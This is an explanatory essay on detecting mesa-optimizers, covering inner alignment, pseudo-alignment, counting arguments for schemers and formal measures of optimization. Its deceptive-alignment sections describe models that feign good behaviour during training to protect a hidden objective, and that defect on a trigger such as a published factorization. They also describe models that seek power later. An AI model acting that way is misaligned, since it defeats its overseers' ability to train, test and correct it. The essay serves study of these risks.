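# Can mesa-optimizers be detected mathematically?

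## What a mesa-optimizer is and why its detection matters

A mesa-optimizer is a trained machine learning model that itself performs optimization. When it runs, it searches among possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented somewhere inside the model. The model acquires this objective during training, rather than from a programmer, because having it led to good performance on the training data. The objective may therefore differ from what the programmers intended. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues introduced the term in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019).

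Detecting a mesa-optimizer means establishing that a particular trained model carries out an internal search, and what it is searching for. The difficulty is mainly that different models can behave identically, rather than a lack of computing power. A model that searches and one that doesn't can give the same outputs on every input anyone has tested, and so can two models that search for different things.

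### How training picks a model

A neural network takes in numbers, such as the pixel values of a picture, multiplies and adds them layer by layer, and outputs other numbers. The multipliers are its parameters, and large models have billions of them. Engineers choose a loss function, which measures how bad the network's outputs are on the training data, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss.

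The usual algorithm is gradient descent. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, compares it to looking for the lowest point of a landscape in the dark by putting down a ball, letting it roll a little, stopping it, and repeating. If J is the loss and θ is one of the parameters, each step replaces θ with θ − ε·∂J/∂θ, where ε is a small number called the learning rate. If ε is small enough, each step lowers the loss until the ball reaches flat ground, which may be only a local dip.

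The same logic applies to reinforcement learning, where a model learns by acting in an environment and training maximizes a reward instead of minimizing a loss.

Apart from some coarse terms, such as a penalty on large parameters, the loss J depends only on the network's outputs for the training data. This matters for detection because, those terms aside, two networks with the same outputs on those data get the same loss, whatever happens inside them. Hanada gives the example of a training set in which several pictures of huskies have snow in the background. Training may then settle at a minimum of J that corresponds to the rule "snow means dog", which works perfectly well on those pictures.

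After training, a network's parameters stay fixed, but its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output, change with every input. Much detection work consists of reading these activations. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict some fact, such as whether there is a wall to the left, from the activations alone. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) warns that probing gives limited support for conclusions about causes or behaviour. For stronger evidence, researchers intervene by changing some activations and checking whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts.

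### The 2019 definition

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through a space of possible outputs, policies, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". They insist that whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs internally, and that input-output behaviour does not settle the question.

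"Risks from Learned Optimization" uses a bottle cap as an example of something that was optimized but is not an optimizer. The cap can be described as maximizing the amount of water that stays in the bottle, but only its designer did any searching. Similarly, gradient descent optimized most image classifiers for low error, but the classifiers do not optimize anything themselves. A network that predicts the outcomes of several plans and then selects the plan with the best predicted outcome would be an optimizer. TreeQN does run a tree search over imagined future states, but its engineers built the search in. The worry is that a network could learn to do something similar through training alone.

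When a trained network runs its own search, there are two optimizers. The training process is the base optimizer, and the loss or reward it uses to select parameters is the base objective. The trained network is the mesa-optimizer, and the criterion it uses in its search is the mesa-objective. "Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta", so it refers to one level down rather than one level up, as Scott Alexander explains in *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022).

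Hubinger and colleagues write the relation between the two levels as a pair of equations. Let π be a policy, meaning a rule for what to do in each situation, and let E stand for the expected value:

θ* = the θ that maximizes E(O_base(π_θ))

π_θ = the π that maximizes E(O_mesa(π | θ))

The first line describes training, which selects the network's parameters θ by how well the resulting policy scores on the base objective. The second line describes the network at work: given θ, it finds the policy that is best according to its mesa-objective. (That it finds the very best one is a simplifying assumption.) The equations contain no comparison between O_mesa and O_base. Training affects the mesa-objective only through the policy, so it can select any mesa-objective that yields a good policy on the training data. After training, the base objective is no longer used, and the mesa-objective determines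 what the network does in unfamiliar situations.

A third objective, the behavioural objective, is the one a system appears to an observer to pursue. Formally, it is what "perfect inverse reinforcement learning" would recover, meaning an ideal procedure for inferring from behaviour a reward function that the behaviour maximizes. It is far from clear how to make that ideal precise. Even a bottle cap has some behavioural objective, because one can always write down a function that assigns 1 if the system does what it in fact does and 0 otherwise. Having a behavioural objective is therefore no evidence that a system performs a search.

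"Risks from Learned Optimization" also illustrates the two levels of optimization with evolution, which selected humans for genetic fitness but produced brains that plan toward other goals, as when people decide not to have children. Its authors do not expect the analogy "to live up to intense scrutiny" and offer it as an evocative illustration and, to some extent, an existence proof.

### Red doors, blue doors

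There can be two gaps between what people want and what a mesa-optimizer does. The base objective may fail to capture what the programmers intend, and closing that gap is the outer alignment problem. The mesa-objective may also differ from the base objective, and closing that gap is the inner alignment problem. Either gap can occur without the other, but *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both can occur together when the specification is flawed and the model also generalizes badly from it.

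Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the inner gap with an agent trained by reinforcement learning to find its way through mazes in which every door is red. The base objective gives a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Another possible objective gives 1 for reaching something red and 0 otherwise. If the doors are the only red things in the mazes, the two objectives always give the same reward there, so more training in those mazes will not separate an agent that searches for routes to doors from one that searches for routes to red things.

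Now put the trained agent in a maze where the doors are blue and some red objects that are not doors lie about. If it makes its way to the blue door, its mesa-objective has agreed with the base objective in a new setting as well as in the old one. A mesa-optimizer for which this holds across settings in general is robustly aligned. If it makes its way, just as skilfully, to a red object, it was pseudo-aligned: the two objectives agreed on the training data and not beyond. (It might also blunder about and reach nothing, which would be a failure of skill and would reveal little about its objective.)

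The maze is a thought experiment, but researchers have run a similar experiment. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze. They then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89% of the time over 102 trials, excluding cases where the route to the gem ran through the line. The agent preferred colour to shape, although the reward function had never favoured either. A follow-up, *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), simplified the mazes and measured preference separately from competence. Its trained agents reached an object in 4 steps on average, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random, so lack of skill cannot explain their choices.

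Pseudo-alignment comes in several kinds, which Hubinger and colleagues illustrate with cleaning robots. In proxy alignment, the mesa-objective is correlated with the base objective in training. A robot that maximizes the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor will keep the floor clean until it finds a way to scatter the dust and sweep it up again. In approximate alignment, the network represents the base objective slightly inaccurately, perhaps because it lacks the capacity for an exact copy. In suboptimality alignment, the network behaves well because of an error. For example, a robot whose mesa-objective is to minimize the amount of stuff in existence will clean well if its model of the world wrongly treats cleaned-up dirt as destroyed, but it would clean less well if it understood physics better.

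### Deceptive alignment

In all these cases the objectives agree by a kind of accident, whereas in deceptive alignment the agreement results from the mesa-optimizer's own planning. The mesa-optimizer accurately models the base objective and predicts that training will alter it if it scores badly. Its search therefore favours actions that score well for the time being, to keep its own objective intact.

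In the original example, an agent on a three-by-three grid starts in the bottom left corner. The base objective is to reach corner A, and the mesa-objective is to reach corner B. There are five episodes, and training can update the agent's parameters only after the first two. If the agent goes to B in either of those, the update replaces its mesa-objective with the base objective, and it goes to A in every later episode. Suppose the agent's model of the world includes all this and its objective counts visits to B over all five episodes. It would get one visit by going to B immediately, but three by going to A twice and then to B three times. It therefore chooses the second plan, and anyone who watches only the two training episodes sees it go to A, as the base objective requires.

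Hanada explains this in terms of gradient descent. Each update is proportional to the gradient of the loss. When outputs satisfy the training criterion, the loss and its gradient stay small, so the parameters and whatever objective they encode hardly change.

According to Hubinger and colleagues, deceptive alignment requires three conditions. First, the mesa-objective must extend across parameter updates; otherwise the model has no reason to influence the next update. Second, the model must represent the fact that it is being selected for a particular objective, and have some information about what that objective is. Third, it must predict that the threat of modification will eventually end, since otherwise temporary good behaviour would not advance its own objective. They distinguished whether these conditions are possible from whether they are likely, and described deceptive alignment as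 hypothetical. Experimenters have since observed related behaviour in language models under test conditions, and Hanada treats this behaviour as an example of deceptive alignment. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger described most current large language models as "pretty well aligned", though, as the title indicates, he did not consider the problem solved.

Deceptive alignment is the main reason detection has become a research problem in its own right. More varied testing, such as painting some doors blue, can at least in principle expose ordinary pseudo-alignment, but a deceptively aligned model passes every test that it classes as part of training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difficulty with two capable systems: one performs its task as intended, and the other pursues a different goal but knows that its operators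 may shut it down if it acts badly. Even with a flawless scoring function, the two behave identically throughout training. Testers also cannot count on making their tests indistinguishable from real use. Hubinger and colleagues list the factorization of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored, among the signals that such a model could wait for. A model that misbehaves only when shown the factors would behave well in any test that present-day engineers could build. Even a model that cannot tell training from deployment might best serve its own objective by defecting at random with some fixed probability.

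### Two misreadings

Hubinger and colleagues define a mesa-optimizer as a network that itself implements an optimization algorithm. They explicitly reject the picture of a separate agent inside the network, which the vocabulary of planning and deception can suggest. They also dropped an earlier term, "optimization daemons", because of its human connotations. The distinction matters for detection because a search procedure may be spread over the same layers that do everything else, so someone looking for a separate component could miss it.

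A model can also have a bad goal without being a mesa-optimizer. In the game CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right end. When they moved the coin, the agent mostly ignored it and ran to the end of the level, dodging obstacles as well as before. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that a model keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. A network could behave this way using a large stock of reflexes, such as going right and jumping at gaps, without any search. Langosco and colleagues state that goal misgeneralization can happen without mesa-optimization, and that their work "does not demonstrate or address" the latter.

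Shah and colleagues build the same caution into their definition, which doesn't require a model to represent a goal internally. In one of their cases, they showed Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of asking for the values of two unknown variables before evaluating an expression. When given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, Gopher asked "What's 6?" One can describe the model as pursuing the goal of asking at least one question before it answers, but it seems less plausible that it searches internally for opportunities to ask.

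Writers also use "inner alignment" inconsistently. Some, including Shah and colleagues, use "inner misalignment" for any gap between the objective that designers specify and the one that behaviour reveals. Hubinger (2020), in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, reserves "inner alignment" for mesa-optimizers and calls the wider property "objective robustness". In the comments, Hubinger explained that "mesa-optimizer" referred to "something mechanistically implementing search", and that a bag of heuristics probably would not count unless the heuristics were guiding a planning process. Only this narrower usage makes detection a question about a network's internals. Under it, a model can be badly misaligned without being a mesa-optimizer, and a mesa-optimizer may have exactly the right objective.

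### Three questions in one

"Can mesa-optimizers be detected?" therefore combines three questions: whether a model contains an optimizer, what that optimizer's objective is, and where that objective differs from the intended one.

The three questions call for different evidence. For the maze agent, the first is whether the network compares possible routes before it moves or maps each view of the maze straight to a step. Answering it leaves the other two open, since an agent that compares routes may be looking for doors or for red things. The second is which of these the search uses as its criterion. The third is in which situations, such as mazes with blue doors, that criterion conflicts with what the programmers intended. For this third question, it doesn't matter whether the fault lies with the mesa-objective or with a badly chosen base objective. The questions don't have to be answered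 in order. Langosco and colleagues found where their agents' apparent goals differed from the reward without knowing whether the agents searched for anything.

Hubinger and colleagues gave theoretical reasons why training might or might not produce mesa-optimizers, but deliberately offered no concrete examples, partly because they expected mesa-optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. They also thought it would be hard to judge whether any given model was one, because interpretability methods were limited and there was "no general and precise definition" of an optimizer. They ran into the same obstacle with formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs and networks. Some tools of the time could in principle check arbitrary statements about a network's activations, but nobody had written a statement for them to check that expressed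 "this network is optimizing".

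## The difference between possible, likely and present

People who disagree about mesa-optimizers are often defending different claims. At least five are in circulation, running roughly from weakest to strongest:

1. Some setting of a network's parameters implements a mesa-optimizer.
2. Training can reach such a setting.
3. Training tends to reach one.
4. This particular trained network is a mesa-optimizer.
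5. Its mesa-objective differs from the base objective in a way that matters.

Each claim needs its own kind of evidence. Researchers can show that a mesa-optimizer is possible by writing down the parameters, as they have done for small transformers that run gradient descent on the examples in their input. Showing that training can reach one requires a training run that ends there, or a proof that gradient descent has a path to it. Showing that training tends to produce them requires many runs, or a theory of which solutions training is likely to find. Showing that one is present in a particular network requires evidence from inside that network, of the kind researchers have gathered from a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Showing that its objective diverges from the intended one in a way that matters requires identifying the objective and finding a realistic situation where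 pursuing it leads to an outcome the designers didn't want.

Showing that a mesa-optimizer is possible does not show that one is likely, and showing that one is likely does not show that a particular network contains one. Some setting of a network's parameters may produce a mesa-optimizer, but gradient descent follows the local slope of the loss and may never come near that setting. Even if training can reach it, it may almost never do so. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) describes an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewarded a classifier for doing badly on held-out data. The "poisoned" networks got nearly every training example right but scored below 53% on new ones, where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary training produced a network that scored 98.5%. The poisoned networks lay close to this one in parameter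 space, but ordinary training did not find them.

Even if a training method produces mesa-optimizers nine times in ten, a particular network trained that way may not be one. Conversely, one confirmed mesa-optimizer proves that training can produce them, but not that it usually does. And a network that does search may be searching for exactly what its designers intended.

Even a wrong objective inside a search may not govern behaviour as one would expect. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital planning system that uses a language model to generate many possible surgical plans, scores each with a classifier trained to predict malpractice lawsuits, and picks the plan with the lowest score. With enough candidates, they argue, the system would find plans that exploit the classifier's errors, such as telling staff to clean the operating room forever and never operate, but it would not start blackmailing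 the administration to prevent lawsuits. The hospital would still be badly run, but the danger differs from that of a system that cunningly pursues its inner objective.

### A budget for search

Most theoretical work concerns whether training tends to produce mesa-optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues proposed a simple formula to explain why it might. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Training can use those bits to select well-tuned fixed responses, or the trained network can do some of the narrowing itself by choosing among actions in each situation.

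Suppose an environment contains N different situations, each of which needs a completely distinct policy. Let P be the number of bits that training applies in total, which should be roughly proportional to the number of training steps. Let x be the number of bits of search that the trained network performs in each situation, and f(x) the number of bits that training must spend to find a network capable of that much search. The remainder, P − f(x), goes into tuning reflexes and has to cover all N situations. The network's own search doesn't need dividing up, because all of it goes into whichever situation has arisen. If training picks the x that gives each situation the most optimization in total, then

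x* = the x that maximizes (P − f(x))/N + x, subject to P − f(x) ≥ 0.

The formula does not specify f. If P = 1000 and f(x) = x², for example, setting the derivative, 1 − 2x/N, to zero gives x = N/2, so N = 10 gives x* = 5. For N = 100 the same rule gives 50, but that much search would require 2,500 bits and training has only 1,000. So x can only reach the square root of 1000, or about 31.6.

| Situations (N) | Search per situation (x*) | Tuning per situation | Total bits | Total without search |
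|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 97.5 | 102.5 | 100 |
| 40 | 20 | 15 | 35 | 25 |
| 100 | 31.6 | 0 | 31.6 | 10 |

Search adds little to the total when there are ten situations, but more than triples it when there are a hundred. Under the formula, the whole budget then goes to search.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with "many questionable simplifying assumptions", and its result depends on three of them. The first is that the situations have nothing in common. If a single set of reflexes served all of them, there would be no division by N, and x* would be 0.5 for any number of situations. The second is that the number of bits needed to find a searcher, f(x), doesn't depend on N, which they defend by arguing that optimization is a general algorithm that looks much the same everywhere. If f(x) were N·x² instead, x* would again be 0.5 at both N = 10 and N = 100. The third is that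 f is smooth. If any search at all took 900 bits up front, then at N = 100 the best searcher would provide 10 bits per situation, the same as pure reflexes.

The computing power a network has for search when it runs also limits x, regardless of P. The formula has no term for the mesa-objective, so at best it explains why training would favour search, not what the search would be for.

### Short descriptions and reachable ones

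Hubinger and colleagues also give an argument from compression, which doesn't depend on a varied environment. If a network is trained on a single maze with a thousand two-way forks, describing the route takes about a thousand bits, but a general routine for solving mazes has the same short description however long the maze is. If training favours short descriptions, it might produce a network that can solve any maze, even though it was trained on only one.

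How strongly training favors search depends on the task and on how strongly it favors short descriptions. Simple rules play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so search would not shorten the description, and random noise has no structure for a classifier to compress. Ordinary training does apply some pressure towards simplicity. Engineers penalize large parameters or make parts of a network share them, and networks tend to fit simple functions even without such measures. But gradient descent sets every parameter directly, whereas evolution selected DNA, which specifies a brain only indirectly. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that this bottleneck forced more compression than deep learning does. A penalty on running time would favor rules worked out in advance over search.

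Both arguments rely on the assumption that training finds whatever is best by some measure. But gradient descent improves a network in small steps, so it can reach a mesa-optimizer only by a path along which performance improves more or less all the way. This could be a serious obstacle, because a network that generates candidate plans but can't yet compare them may score no better than one that generates none. The loss would then not reward the ability to generate plans. Such a path is more likely in larger networks and in networks with memory that can store intermediate results. We can't tell from the toy model or the maze whether one exists for a given task and architecture.

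### Can the smallest circuit be a mesa-optimizer?

Even if pressure for short descriptions favours search, pressure to use little computation might exclude it. Hubinger and colleagues speculatively conjectured that no boolean circuit (a loop-free arrangement of simple logic gates) that solves a problem with the fewest gates, or with the least depth, can be a mesa-optimizer. A proof would have let researchers rule out mesa-optimizers among such circuits without looking inside them.

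The idea goes back to Christiano (2018), who asked in *Open question* whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem can be a "daemon", roughly a deceptively aligned mesa-optimizer. Christiano suspected that it can't. A daemon reasons about whether to perform well, and during training it always concludes that it should. A circuit that skipped this reasoning and just performed well would give the same answers with fewer gates, so the daemon would not be the smallest circuit.

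This is only an intuition, and Christiano described two obstacles to proving it. First, nobody has a good enough definition of a daemon. Second, the natural proof would show how to build the smaller circuit from any daemon, but a daemon's parts may be hopelessly tangled, in the extreme case by deliberate cryptographic scrambling. Then no efficient procedure could extract the smaller circuit, even if one exists. The intuition also applies only to the reasoning about whether to cooperate, not to any search for the answer itself. So it supports the claim that smallest circuits aren't deceptive much better than it supports the broader conjecture that they aren't mesa-optimizers.

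*Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (Hubinger, 2019) argues that even the narrower hope fails under two assumptions. First, for some collection of tasks, the smallest circuit that scores well enough on average works by searching for a policy suited to the task at hand and then running it. Each task might be to classify an image according to given training data, for example. Second, on at least one task in the collection, this search finds a deceptive policy.

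We can merge the collection into one big task. Each episode begins by drawing one of the original tasks with equal probability, then follows that task's rules and rewards, with no way to cross into another. A policy's expected score on the merged task is its average score on the original ones. The smallest circuit that reaches the required score is therefore the same as before, and it still runs a deceptive policy whenever the bad task comes up. So there is a single task whose smallest solution behaves deceptively. This happens because the smallest circuit for finding policies doesn't necessarily find small policies.

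The algebra is sound, but the conclusion depends mostly on the assumptions. As a reader pointed out beneath the post, the proof uses no property of deception and would work for any other behaviour. Another reader questioned the first assumption, asking why the circuit wouldn't have good policies built in, with no learning, if computation is all that counts. Hubinger answers that a stored table grows with every task added and a learning algorithm does not, so with enough tasks the learning algorithm is smaller. This is plausible but unproved. The argument also assumes that some smallest circuit searches for policies, which is almost the negation of the 2019 conjecture, so it can't count as a refutation of that conjecture.

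Engineers normally fix a network's size and running time before training begins, and gradient descent doesn't look for the smallest circuit. Hubinger notes that the example doesn't straightforwardly carry over to real machine learning systems.

### Counting schemers

For deceptive alignment the best-known argument is one about numbers. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, defines a schemer as a model that performs well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later, for itself or for other AIs. The argument that schemers are likely can be set out as follows:

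1. Training has produced a model that pursues goals, understands that it is in training, and scores highly.
2. For such a model, scoring highly now is a good way to gain power later.
3. Power is useful for almost any long-term goal. A model that wants paperclips, staples or happiness over all time will therefore score highly.
4. A model that isn't scheming scores highly only if its goal is quite specific. If the reward is for gold coins, it has to want gold coins, something that closely tracks them, or the reward itself.
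5. So among high-scoring models there are more schemers than non-schemers, and other things equal, one should expect training to select a schemer.

This is a better argument than saying that most possible goals are bad, because it counts only the high-scoring models that training selects. That reasoning about possible goals would also prove that nobody can build a car, since most arrangements of car parts aren't cars.

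Each step is open to doubt, and Carlsmith raises many of the doubts himself. Scheming may be a poor strategy, because training might keep changing a model's goals while it schemes, or because the power it seeks might come too late or be too unlikely to justify the effort. Schemers also have to do extra reasoning, which may lower their performance. Carlsmith concludes that the argument has force only if we accept that advanced models will pursue goals and understand their situation, that many goals would lead to scheming, and that schemers would perform close to optimally.

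The last step, which treats every high-scoring model as equally likely to come out of training, is the most contested. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but Bob prefers Mexican food, the number of restaurants is a bad guide to where he had dinner. Carlsmith also points out that even if there were 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal, a hundred steps of gradient descent would cancel that advantage if each step could halve the set of candidates, and large training runs have many more steps than that. Carlsmith therefore relies more on a "hazy" version of the argument: there seem to be lots of ways to end up with a schemer, so without a good reason why training would avoid them, the possibility deserves substantial weight. Based on the whole report, Carlsmith estimates a probability of about 25% that training would produce a schemer, for a coherently goal-directed,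 somewhat better than human model trained by standard methods on varied, long tasks.

Belrose and Pope reject both the hazy version and the strict one. They show that the same reasoning leads to a false conclusion about a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so 19,999 to the power of 99,999,008 functions get all 992 examples right. Practically all of those functions are wrong about nearly everything else. By this reasoning the network should fail on new sums, but it doesn't. They argue that both arguments depend on the principle of indifference, the rule that one should give every outcome equal probability when nothing favours any of them. They put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

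Replies beneath the essay objected that it counts functions, whereas training picks parameters, and many more parameter settings implement a simple function than a complicated one. Counting parameter settings, or weighting each function by its simplicity, removes the prediction that networks fail on new sums. The worry about schemers may remain, because a simple specification can leave the long-term goal almost arbitrary. Another reader responded that if simplicity determines the weights, it is unclear what counting contributes.

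The choice of what to count can change the answer. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than a side of the equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The answer is 1/3 if the chord joins two random points on the circle, 1/2 if it crosses a radius at right angles at a random point, and 1/4 if its midpoint is chosen at random within the disc. "Random" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how the chord is drawn. The paper still treats counts as some evidence, though weaker evidence the further they are from how training works.

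The addition example seems decisive against the strict argument, but it doesn't justify putting the probability of scheming as low as 0.1%. The fact that networks generalize shows that training strongly favours some of the solutions that fit the data over others. A schemer, however, pursues the same goal in training and afterwards, so it hasn't failed to generalize. The question is whether training disfavours schemers in particular. Belrose and Pope briefly give some reasons to think it does, for instance that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour abruptly on a subtle cue. Such reasons can be tested, and they will probably do more to settle the question than further counting.

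### From a probability to a particular network

Even a completely repaired counting argument would only give a probability for a type of model, and that probability would be the same for every network trained in the same way. Statisticians call this a prior, the probability one assigns before examining the particular network.

A test can change that probability only if schemers and non-schemers tend to give different results. If both kinds of model always pass a behavioural test, someone who began at 25% stays there, as does someone who began at 0.1%. If an internal test flags 90% of schemers and wrongly flags 5% of other models, a flag raises the first person's probability to about 86%, but the second's to less than 2%. The prior therefore matters a good deal when interpreting a detector's results, and so does the dispute over counting. But the prior can't replace the detector, because it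 doesn't depend on what is inside the particular network being tested.

Observing a trained network's behaviour may not reveal whether it uses search. Langosco and colleagues observed, rather than predicted, a wrong behavioural objective when their CoinRun agent ran past a coin that had been moved. A reader of Belrose and Pope's essay pointed to another result from the CoinRun work, that placing the coin randomly in just a couple of per cent of training episodes fixed the problem. Many bizarre policies would have fitted those episodes too, so the result is some evidence against the crudest counting arguments. It doesn't show whether the agent used search, because the extra episodes could have corrected either a planner whose objective was to reach the end of the level or a set of reflexes for running right.

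## What counts as an optimizer inside a network

Hubinger and colleagues (2019) define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through candidates, such as outputs or plans, for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. The search, the candidates and the objective are easy to recognize in a hand-written chess program, but much harder to recognize in a billion learned weights.

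### Six hard cases

The bottle cap is the easiest of these cases to rule out. It keeps water in without searching through any candidates, so it fails the search requirement and we don't need to check whether it has an objective.

A lookup table is a program that stores one answer for each possible input. Suppose someone runs a strong chess program on every position and records its moves in a table. The table then plays exactly as well as the program, but it doesn't count as an optimizer, because an optimizer must search over outputs or plans and rank them by an objective. The table only searches for the row that matches the current position, and never compares moves by how good they are. The chess program searched for good moves before the table existed, so that search wasn't internal to the table.

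A tic-tac-toe player that follows fixed rules is a less clear case. It might complete a line of three if possible, otherwise block the opponent's line, otherwise take the centre, and so on. To apply the first rule, the player can check each empty square to see whether it completes a line. This is a search over moves with a criterion, though only one move deep. But a programmer could instead write the rule as a list of board patterns with a reply to each, so that the player never checks individual squares. The definition sets no minimum number of candidates or search depth, so whether the player counts as an optimizer depends on how the programmer wrote the rule.

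TreeQN, whose engineers built in a tree search, meets all three conditions, and Hubinger and colleagues call it an optimizer by design. It may not count as a mesa-optimizer, because they reserve that term for optimizers that arise through training. Training still determines how TreeQN rates imagined states, so those ratings can go wrong much as a mesa-objective can. Such a network would also make a good control for detection methods, because its engineers know where the search is. A method that can't find the search there is unlikely to find one elsewhere.

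A network may have compressed the results of search into heuristics. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* (2023) compares this to a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who has no time to work through a tree of moves and relies on habits formed by years of doing so. Similarly, AlphaGo Zero normally combines a network with a tree search, but the network alone still plays very well, with an Elo rating of 3055. The network might be simulating moves internally, or its heuristics might merely approximate what a simulation would find. If it uses only heuristics, it isn't searching and needn't represent winning anywhere, so it fails two of the three parts of the definition. But a network could mix heuristics and search in many ways, and the definition doesn't set a point at which a mixture becomes an optimizer.

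The last case is a single gradient step. Suppose part of a network has to choose x so that (x − a)² is small, where a comes from the input. If x starts at 0, the slope is −2a, and a step with learning rate ½ moves x to a, which is exactly the minimum. But the same calculation can be described as copying a. It produces one candidate and never scores it, so it's unclear whether it searches at all. Hubinger and colleagues do count gradient descent as a search through possible parameters, but they don't specify how many steps it takes. This matters because von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, in *Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers*, use "mesa-optimization" for a learned process inside the forward pass of a transformer. (A transformer is the kind of network behind most language models, and a forward pass is one trip from input to output.)

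A loose reading of the definition would count even more systems as optimizers. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* notes that one could call every attention layer, the part of a transformer that weighs which inputs to use, a search, since it scans many inputs and picks some out. Hubinger and colleagues were worried about systems that push towards a coherent but unsafe objective, not about attention layers as such. They assumed that search would give a system enough structure to have such an objective, but they concede in a footnote that it's unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for that. So a network could fail to meet their definition and still be dangerous in the way they had in mind.

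### Measuring optimization by its results

Other definitions leave the mechanism aside and look at what a system achieves. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed measuring how small a target the system hits. This requires an ordering of outcomes from worst to best and a way of counting them. Then

bits of optimization = log₂ (number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the actual one).

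Suppose a delivery robot has 1,024 possible routes and takes one of the four shortest. If we count those four as equally good, one route in 256 is as good as the robot's, so it has achieved 8 bits of optimisation (log₂ 256). *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) calculates 19.9 bits for a one-in-a-million outcome, but raises the question of what exactly a million random tries would be. The robot's score also depends on what we compare its route with. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) compares outcomes with a default distribution, which could describe what happens if the system does nothing in particular. If the robot's default is a printed list of routes that gives one of the four shortest half the time, the robot has achieved only 1 bit.

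The preference ordering causes more trouble than the counting, because an ordering can be made up to fit any outcome. If thirty coin flips produce exactly the sequence someone wanted, the result counts as 30 bits of optimization, and we can imagine someone wanting any sequence. Yudkowsky's answer is to describe a system as pursuing a goal only if doing so shortens the description of its behavior by more than the length of the goal's description. A coin that always lands heads doesn't meet this condition, because "it always lands heads" is already short.

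Kosoy's measure of agency is roughly the bits of optimization a policy achieves relative to some goal, minus the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies the goal. A typical sequence of thirty coin flips achieves 30 bits relative to the goal of producing that exact sequence, but the goal takes about 30 bits to specify, so the score is about zero. A robot that achieves 200 bits on a goal that takes 40 bits to specify would score 160. The goal with the highest score gives an estimate of what the system is optimizing for, and the score measures how strongly it does so. However, the shortest program is generally impossible to compute.

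*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) uses a similar but simpler measure. It measures how much more likely a policy is to arise from picking a random reward function and finding a nearly optimal policy for it than from picking a policy at random. When both sources are equally common, this ratio equals p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the policy came from the reward function. A classifier that outputs p = 0.9 therefore gives a score of 9. Xu and Rivera trained such classifiers on 10,000 randomly generated environments with ten states and four actions each. The most informative feature was whether the policy stayed put, which optimal policies did less often than random ones.

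They also fine-tuned copies of Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, either on every token (a word or piece of a word) or on one random token per sequence. A classifier that read the models' activations could tell the two kinds apart, even on a different set of mathematics problems. But the two kinds were defined by how they had been trained, and nobody had established that either contained a search. The experiment is evidence that training leaves traces in the activations, but it doesn't show that a classifier can detect an optimizer.

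Measuring optimization in bits also doesn't settle which system did the optimizing. Yudkowsky notes that the chess computer Deep Blue was a single effort for its programmers, but has to find good moves afresh in each game. Which system gets the credit depends on where we draw the boundary. The chess table from earlier also gets the same score as the program that filled it in. Kosoy's measure and maximum entropy goal-directedness, another measure based on behaviour, also fail to distinguish the table from the program.

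### Pushing the system off course

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a broad set of starting points, its basin of attraction, into a much smaller target set, even if it is disturbed on the way. A ball in a valley qualifies. A satellite doesn't, because it stays in its new orbit after a nudge. A bottle of water with its cap on doesn't either, because water that gets outside has no tendency to go back in.

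Flint's best example is a short program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent on (x² − 2)². Starting from x = 1, the slope is −4, so with a learning rate of 0.001 the first step moves x to 1.004. If someone overwrites x with 5 while the program is running, it will still return to 1.414, whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after a change like that. The basin, meaning the set of values from which the program reaches 1.414, is smaller than Flint describes, since he includes every number the computer can represent. If you overwrite x with −1, it settles at −1.414, and if you overwrite it with 100, each step overshoots by more than the last and x grows in size without limit.

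This suggests changing some of a network's activations partway through a computation to see whether the later layers bring it back to the same result. A recovery would be interesting, but it wouldn't show that the network optimizes. NicholasKees and janus (2022) point out in *Searching for Search* that an image classifier narrows a vast range of noisy pictures, layer by layer, to one prediction. That is movement from a large set to a small one, but few people would call it the kind of optimization that matters here. Flint doesn't count a face-recognition network as an optimizing system, but the definition was meant for whole physical systems, usually including an environment, and it applies less clearly to the inside of a network.

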